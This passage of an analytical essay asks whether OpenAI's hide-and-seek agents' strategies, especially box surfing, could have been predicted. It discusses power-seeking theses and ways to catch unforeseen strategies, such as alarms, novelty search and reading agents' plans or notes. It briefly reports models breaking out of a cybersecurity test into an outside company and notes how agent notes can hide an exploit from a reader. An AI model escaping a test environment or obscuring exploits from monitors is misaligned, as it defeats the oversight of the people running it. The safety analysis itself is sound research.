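Tarsney takes a middle position. He assumes an agent that maximizes its expected reward and a designer who knows almost nothing about its goals. By his definition, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the option with more lotteries. If that option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

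These results are close to trivial, as Tarsney more or less admits, but they cover many cases. With some idealization, a surviving agent could do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, so survival never narrows the range of outcomes it can bring about. Free information doesn't narrow that range either, because the agent can ignore it. The results also imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to reach a more powerful position.

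The difficulty is that most real options can't be ranked in this way. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can work without further knowledge of the agent's goals. His proof uses a choice that is easy to follow with four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The expected reward depends on how many outcomes satisfy the agent:

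| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy prefers options that protect against the worst outcome, while one whose goal is hard to satisfy prefers options that make the best outcome more likely. A designer can't predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind of agent it is, even if one option is labeled more powerful.

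Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. He expects it to be more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly complete control, since such control would help with almost any goal. In a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, the thesis may be of little use for predicting what each will do.

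### Which version the experiments test

The multi-agent experiments bear mainly on Goal Realization. Controlling the ramps helped both hiders and seekers, and disabling rivals helped agents collect apples and protect food. These are only a few goals in a few small worlds, and the same means didn't help everywhere. In Gathering, agents had little reason to tag one another when apples were plentiful. Some other evidence from OpenAI's arena points against convergence. Agents rewarded for novelty moved the boxes a great deal only when their reward depended on the boxes' positions alone, so controlling objects wasn't useful for every goal there.

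The experiments also give some support to Goal Pursuit, since the agents adopted these means without any reward for doing so. But a hider has almost nothing to weigh against staying out of sight, so the conflict that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank can't arise. This makes the experiments an easy case for Goal Pursuit, and they provide no evidence about agents with several competing aims.

The experiments offer almost no evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The closest they come is the hiders' last strategy, which was to lock every box and ramp in the arena. Each loose object was a real threat and took only a few steps to lock, so the strategy doesn't show that the hiders would seek control without limit, or how much they would have sacrificed for more of it.

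A more direct test of the thesis would keep the arena the same, draw many rewards at random, train new agents on each and count how many learn to secure the boxes and ramps. Researchers could then repeat the count with different opponents, or with none. Baker's group tried only a few rewards, mostly about seeing, hiding or food, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of final goals.

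## What the designers expected and what they missed

Hide-and-seek shows a failure of foresight only if OpenAI's team did not expect the strategies its agents learned. The evidence of what the team expected is a handful of remarks in the paper, OpenAI's post about the project, and press reports from the following months.

### Expectations stated afterwards

Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted hiding, chasing and fort building, and that none of the first four strategies surprised them. Doyle (2019), in *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*, goes further and lists all four as expected. The accounts agree that box surfing surprised the team.

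| Strategy | What the team expected, by later accounts |
|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Predicted (Quanta Magazine, Doyle) |
| Fort building | Predicted (Quanta Magazine, Doyle) |
| Ramp use | Expected (Doyle); no surprise (Quanta Magazine) |
| Ramp defence | Expected (Doyle); no surprise (Quanta Magazine); thought to be the last strategy (Baker and colleagues) |
| Box surfing | Not expected (Bowen Baker, in Quanta Magazine) |
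| Surf defence | No separate statement, but unexpected if ramp defence was to be the last |

Calling ramp use "no surprise" is a weaker claim than calling it "predicted", because someone who watches a seeker drag a ramp to a wall may find the strategy obvious without having thought of it before. Only Doyle says the team predicted ramp use, and she doesn't name or quote anyone to support this.

Her fourth outcome also differs from what the paper describes. She writes that hiders hoard the ramps inside their forts, but in the main game they dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there. Quanta Magazine's pictures show both versions. The team may have expected hiders to keep the ramps away from seekers, but not by any particular method.

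It is also a little unclear how surprised the designers were. Baker told Benson that the team was "probably the most surprised" by box surfing, so other strategies may have surprised them less. OpenAI wrote that it didn't know the environment supported "some" of the strategies, but of the six, only box surfing clearly fits that description. Surf defence needs only the lock action, which the designers included deliberately.

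All these statements date from after the experiment, when the results were known. The team had also trained agents in earlier builds of the game, including the one where hiders ran away forever. The researchers may therefore have expected some strategies in the published runs because they had already seen them.

The paper's admission about ramp defence is more credible than the claims that the team expected the first four strategies, because researchers have less reason to misremember a prediction that failed. The same reasoning applies to the fort around the food, which Baker's group expected but the hiders never built.

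The game's design is the closest thing to a prediction written down beforehand. It includes locks that the other team can't undo, a head start for the hiders, and ramps, so the designers had presumably thought about barricades and about climbing over them, at least by the final version. Nothing in the design suggests that anyone had thought about riding on a box.

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published an essay on autocurricula in March 2019, six months before the hide-and-seek paper. According to the essay, as quoted in Quanta Magazine, innovations arise when a disturbance pushes a system to where "previously well-adapted solutions no longer work". This describes hide-and-seek well, but it would describe almost any sequence of strategies just as well.

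### That, which and when

A designer might predict *that* the losing side will find a counter-strategy, *which* one it will find, or *when* it will find it. Some of these predictions are much harder than others, and people who call a result "unsurprising" often have only the first in mind.

Baker and colleagues write that they "originally believed" ramp defence would be the final stage, but they were wrong. *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules*, a TechCrunch report republished by the World Economic Forum (2019), describes the belief more weakly, saying the team thought "maybe" this was the end. The belief was reasonable because the seekers had one way into a fort, the hiders had taken it away, and nothing new was happening.

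A prediction that agents will find another new strategy is not very useful unless it comes with a date, or at least a rule for how long to keep watching. Without one, no amount of waiting can refute it. If 100 million games pass without a new strategy, whoever made the prediction can ask for another 100 million.

Suppose the team had decided at 110 million games how long to wait for another new strategy before stopping. The gaps so far had been 25, 75 and 10 million games. A cautious researcher might have waited three times the longest gap, or 225 million games, and stopped at 335 million. Surfing appeared at about 380 million, which was about half a day later at the speed of OpenAI's system.

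Nobody on the team is on record as predicting when any strategy would appear, and they probably could not have, because timing depends on the batch size and on details of the locks. The paper's two figures for the timing of ramp defence differ by a fifth.

The team was best at predicting the early strategies, probably because they were familiar from human experience. Children playing hide-and-seek run, hide behind things and climb over them. The computer scientist David Silver describes a similar pattern in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from self-play. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, he recalls that over 40 days of training it discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for sequences that no human knew. An expert could have predicted much of the early learning from a Go textbook, but not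 the new sequences.

Asking what a person would do works well for predicting early strategies but poorly for predicting late ones. Dharna's group notes that people who design tasks tend to assume an agent will approach them as a human would, so they leave some of the constraints unwritten.

### Box surfing on paper

Children's playground games offer no example of box surfing, but the designers could have worked out the strategy from their own rules. The two most important rules are that the move action pushes an agent sideways whether or not it is touching the floor, and that a grabbed box moves with the agent holding it.

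Let the agent have mass $m$ and the box mass $M$. The move action applies a force $F$, the friction coefficient between the box and the floor is $\mu$, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

1. An agent on top of a box can still push itself sideways with force $F$, because the first rule makes no exception for agents that are off the ground.
2. If it has grabbed the box, the second rule makes agent and box move together, as one body of mass $m + M$.
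3. Friction with the floor can resist with a force of at most $\mu(m+M)g$. If $F$ is larger than that, the pair accelerates at

$$a = \frac{F}{m+M} - \mu g$$

4. The agent can therefore ride the box to any place where the box can slide.
5. Forts consist of boxes and walls and have no roof, so an agent on top of a box can drop into one.
6. An agent can get onto a loose box by dragging it to a ramp, even a locked one, and jumping across.
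7. Seekers can therefore get into a fort as long as they can reach one ramp and one loose box.

For a person riding a real crate, the term with $F$ would be zero.

Step 3 requires $F$ to be large enough, and the designers had good reason to think it was, because they knew that agents could drag boxes along the floor. An agent dragging a box has to overcome the friction under both of them, and the total weight on the floor is the same when the agent rides the box. If agents and boxes have about the same coefficient of friction with the floor, any force that can drag a box can also move it with a rider on top. The simulation may not match this reasoning exactly, but the designers could have checked within minutes by placing an agent on a box and switching on the move action.

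The last step also implies how the hiders will respond. Seekers can still use a locked ramp, so the hiders have to lock the boxes. A designer who had reasoned this far on paper would have predicted the fifth and sixth strategies together.

According to Doyle, OpenAI hadn't known beforehand that surfing was possible. The team had written the movement rule that allowed it, but hadn't searched through the consequences of the rules.

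That search could have been quite small. An agent can stand on the floor, a ramp or a box, and it can hold nothing, a ramp or a box. Someone could have tried the move action in all nine combinations in an afternoon. A search for complete strategies would be much larger, since there are $9^4 = 6{,}561$ sequences of just four combinations. But designers don't need to find a complete strategy to notice the problem, because an agent gliding around on a box it is holding is odd enough to make them ask what a seeker could do with that movement.

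Choosing what to list is easier in hindsight. I included what the agent stands on because I already knew that surfing depends on it. A designer who didn't know about surfing might have listed speeds, distances or the number of teammates nearby, and every extra item multiplies the combinations. A causal influence diagram has the same weakness, because someone has to think of a variable before drawing an arrow to it.

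When the physics engine has errors, correct reasoning from the rules gives the wrong answer. Benson reports that agents pushed ramps out through the arena's outer walls at certain angles, even though the rule that solid bodies can't pass through each other implies that a ramp inside the arena stays inside. Quanta Magazine describes that rule fairly when it writes that the simulator "prevented real-world impossibilities like agents walking through walls".

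To discover this, the designers would have had to suspect that the walls might be faulty and then test them by pushing ramps into them. Testing every direction in one-degree steps at ten speeds takes 3,600 pushes. OpenAI ran about 4,000 games in parallel, each lasting about three and a half seconds, so the whole test would have fitted into one round. It might still have missed an effect that requires an angle between those tested, or a second object in the corner.

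### Does it surprise anyone after Dota and StarCraft?

Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, was unimpressed by the result and saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work. He said in Quanta Magazine that it was good to have the demonstration, but asked, "does it surprise us after Dota and StarCraft?" By then OpenAI's agents had beaten a professional team at the battle game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human StarCraft II players.

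OpenAI says it trained the hide-and-seek agents with the same infrastructure and algorithms it used for its Dota team and for Dactyl, its robot hand. After earlier results in games such as Dota, nobody should have been surprised that competing agents come up with something new.

Igor Mordatch, one of the hide-and-seek researchers, replied that this game was different because it gave the agents room to grow. In Quanta Magazine's paraphrase, the agents taught themselves to make their own tools. This overstates the result, because the agents used boxes and ramps that the designers had supplied. They put boxes together into forts but didn't make a new kind of tool. Mordatch also found it hard to imagine a Dota or Go agent leaving its game to solve real problems. But the hide-and-seek agents' skills didn't carry over well to other tasks in their own simulator, so it is not clear that they were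 any closer to solving real problems.

A better answer to Jaśkowski is that OpenAI had built the Dota agents. Some of the people best placed to use experience with Dota to predict what would happen in hide-and-seek therefore worked there, yet the hide-and-seek team still thought the agents would develop no new strategies after ramp defence. Dota and StarCraft made surprises likely, but there was nothing in either game to suggest what a seeker might do with a box. Jaśkowski was also speaking after the results, including box surfing, were public.

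Surfing has no bearing on his separate doubts about usefulness. An experiment can be a poor way to develop useful machines and still be good evidence of how well designers predict their agents' behavior.

### Is there a seventh strategy?

Baker and colleagues also predicted that the game would probably produce no strategies beyond these six unless somebody extended it. The World Economic Forum article likewise calls surf defence the apparent "end of the line". Unlike the remarks about the first four strategies, this is a written prediction that later experiments could test.

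There is a decent argument for expecting no new strategy from the seekers. If the hiders lock every box and ramp and stay inside a closed fort, the seekers have no objects left to use. In practice, small teams of hiders often run out of time to lock everything, so some games still have loose objects. Seekers could get better at using these without developing what should count as a new strategy.

The team had earlier thought the game was over at ramp defence. Surf defence, the last change, appeared at about 458 million games, and Benson gives the total as nearly 500 million. The team therefore watched at most about 42 million games without seeing anything new, which is shorter than three of the five earlier gaps between changes.

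A crude calculation shows how little this tells us. The five gaps average about 92 million games. Suppose that new strategies keep arriving at random at that average rate. The chance of seeing none in 42 million games is then

$$e^{-42/92} \approx 0.63$$

One should therefore expect a quiet period most of the time, even if the game has more strategies to come. The model is too simple, because it treats every strategy as equally hard to find. If later strategies are harder to find, the gaps between discoveries get longer, and 42 million games without a new one are even weaker evidence that none remain.

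Some other behaviours OpenAI observed also make the forecast look fragile. Some hiders pushed ramps out of the arena rather than locking them, and some seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air rather than riding boxes. Both behaviours depend on details of a particular build, and it isn't clear whether either was possible in the final one. But nobody can rule out an error in the engine by reasoning about what is left to do with boxes and ramps.

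None of the later hide-and-seek games described above tests the forecast. Kamal's drones and Chen's lone hider played by different rules, and the language models in *AgentGarten* played at most 50 games. The food games don't count against the forecast either, because they change the rewards and so extend the game.

A simple, direct test of the forecast would be to keep training in OpenAI's released environment for 540 million games after surf defence appears, twice the longest gap so far. The run would end at about one billion games and, at OpenAI's 2019 speed, take between ten and eleven days, roughly twice as long as the original. A new strategy would refute the forecast. If none appeared, that would be much better evidence for it than the existing 42 million games, although a few independent runs would be better still.

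### Noticing a strategy that nobody predicted

According to Doyle, Baker told IEEE Spectrum that unexpected behaviours could become a safety problem in more complex environments. A designer who fails to predict a strategy can still try to detect it early.

Baker's group tracked how much agents moved and locked objects. These statistics work well for detecting strategies that change how much agents handle objects. Fort building and ramp defence both showed up in the statistics because hiders began locking objects they used to leave loose, but box surfing barely did. OpenAI expects good statistics of this kind to become harder and more expensive to design as environments grow.

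OpenAI also considered ratings such as Elo, which is used in chess, and TrueSkill. These estimate a policy's strength from its results against other policies. They can show that later seekers beat earlier ones, which the reward alone can't. But a seeker could gain as many points by learning to run faster as by learning to surf.

OpenAI itself proposed tests for particular skills, such as the five tasks that Baker's group gave the trained agents. These tests would have been a poor way to detect new strategies. Some of the scores hardly changed from one stage to the next, and even a rising score wouldn't show that seekers had started to ride boxes.

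A cheaper option is to write down what should never happen and have the program raise an alarm when it does. In hide-and-seek the list might include:

- a ramp or box outside the arena
- a seeker that changes position during the preparation phase
- an agent that travels a long way without touching the floor
- an agent higher than the top of a ramp

The first alarm would catch ramps going through the wall, and the second would catch hiders pushing frozen seekers into a corner. The third would catch surfing, and the last would catch ramp launching. I chose these alarms already knowing the strategies, so they would do less well on a new game. Still, each checks a general assumption about bodies and rules that a designer could write down without having thought of the strategy that breaks it. Such alarms miss strategies that break no assumption, such as Diplodocus's odd fleets in Diplomacy, and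 strategies that break assumptions the designers don't realise they are making.

Some of those assumptions concern the test rather than the game. According to a speech by Audrey Tang, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into an outside company. Tunguz reports in *The OpenAI Hack & the Question of Intent* that the agents had shared notes with one another.

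### Agents as testers

Designers can use learning agents as testers. They train the agents in an unfinished environment, watch what they exploit, repair the environment and train again. Hide-and-seek took shape in roughly this way, and endless running was one of the problems to fix in early builds. But agents stop looking for other exploits once they have one that wins, and they find strategies that need several steps, such as surfing, only after long training.

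A designer could test a defence more directly by building a fort by hand, locking the ramps at the edge of the arena, and training only the seekers to get in. The designer would not have to wait for the hiders to learn anything, and if the seekers got in, the defence would have a hole. Baker's group report no such test. The training might still take a long time, because a seeker has to complete most of the surfing sequence before it sees anyone. The test would also find holes only in the defence that the designer thought to build.

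Another approach is to reward variety. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Batra and others in which a program collected as many different ways of walking as it could for a simulated humanoid. It sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the humanoid's feet had to touch the ground some of the time. They then removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips, with both feet in the air nearly all the time.

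The search found this because the researchers had left a place for a result they thought impossible. An ordinary training run would probably have missed it, since the rule about falling ended every episode in which the behaviour could have begun. A similar search in hide-and-seek might sort behaviours by how far an agent travels while off the floor. As with the alarms, somebody has to choose what to sort by, and a search that sorted only by how far boxes move could easily overlook surfing again.

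Testers that look for novelty can also get stuck in one part of a game and leave the rest untested. In another of the collection's cases, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens that looked different from those it had already seen. The agent left the first room quickly but then stayed in a corner of the starting town, where the animated water and flowers kept producing new images. Whidden found the cause by checking where the agent was standing. After he raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

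Dharna's group conclude that a new reward function should remain "untrusted even after extensive experimentation". This is sensible, but designers still need a way to decide when to stop testing.

### Reading plans and notes

In 2025, Bush and colleagues read a Sokoban agent's planned route from its network while the agent was still choosing its next move. A monitor based on this method could flag an unusual plan before the agent carries it out. But the researchers had to train a separate classifier for each kind of fact they wanted to read, and they chose facts that matter in Sokoban. A monitor for hide-and-seek that reads only where hiders plan to put boxes would not detect a seeker's plan to ride one.

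The agents in *AgentGarten* (2026) wrote down lessons in ordinary language between rounds. A person or another language model could search such notes for anything new without deciding in advance what to measure. Such notes would have made the move to ramps easy to spot, provided that the agents wrote down what actually made them win. Nobody has shown that agents reliably do this, and an agent may describe an exploit in such ordinary terms that a reader misses it, for example by accurately describing surfing as "use the box to reach the fort".

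Both methods work only on what an agent has already learned. At 200 million games, ramp defence was well established, but surfing would not appear for another 180 million games, so the agents probably had no plan to ride a box that either method could have detected.
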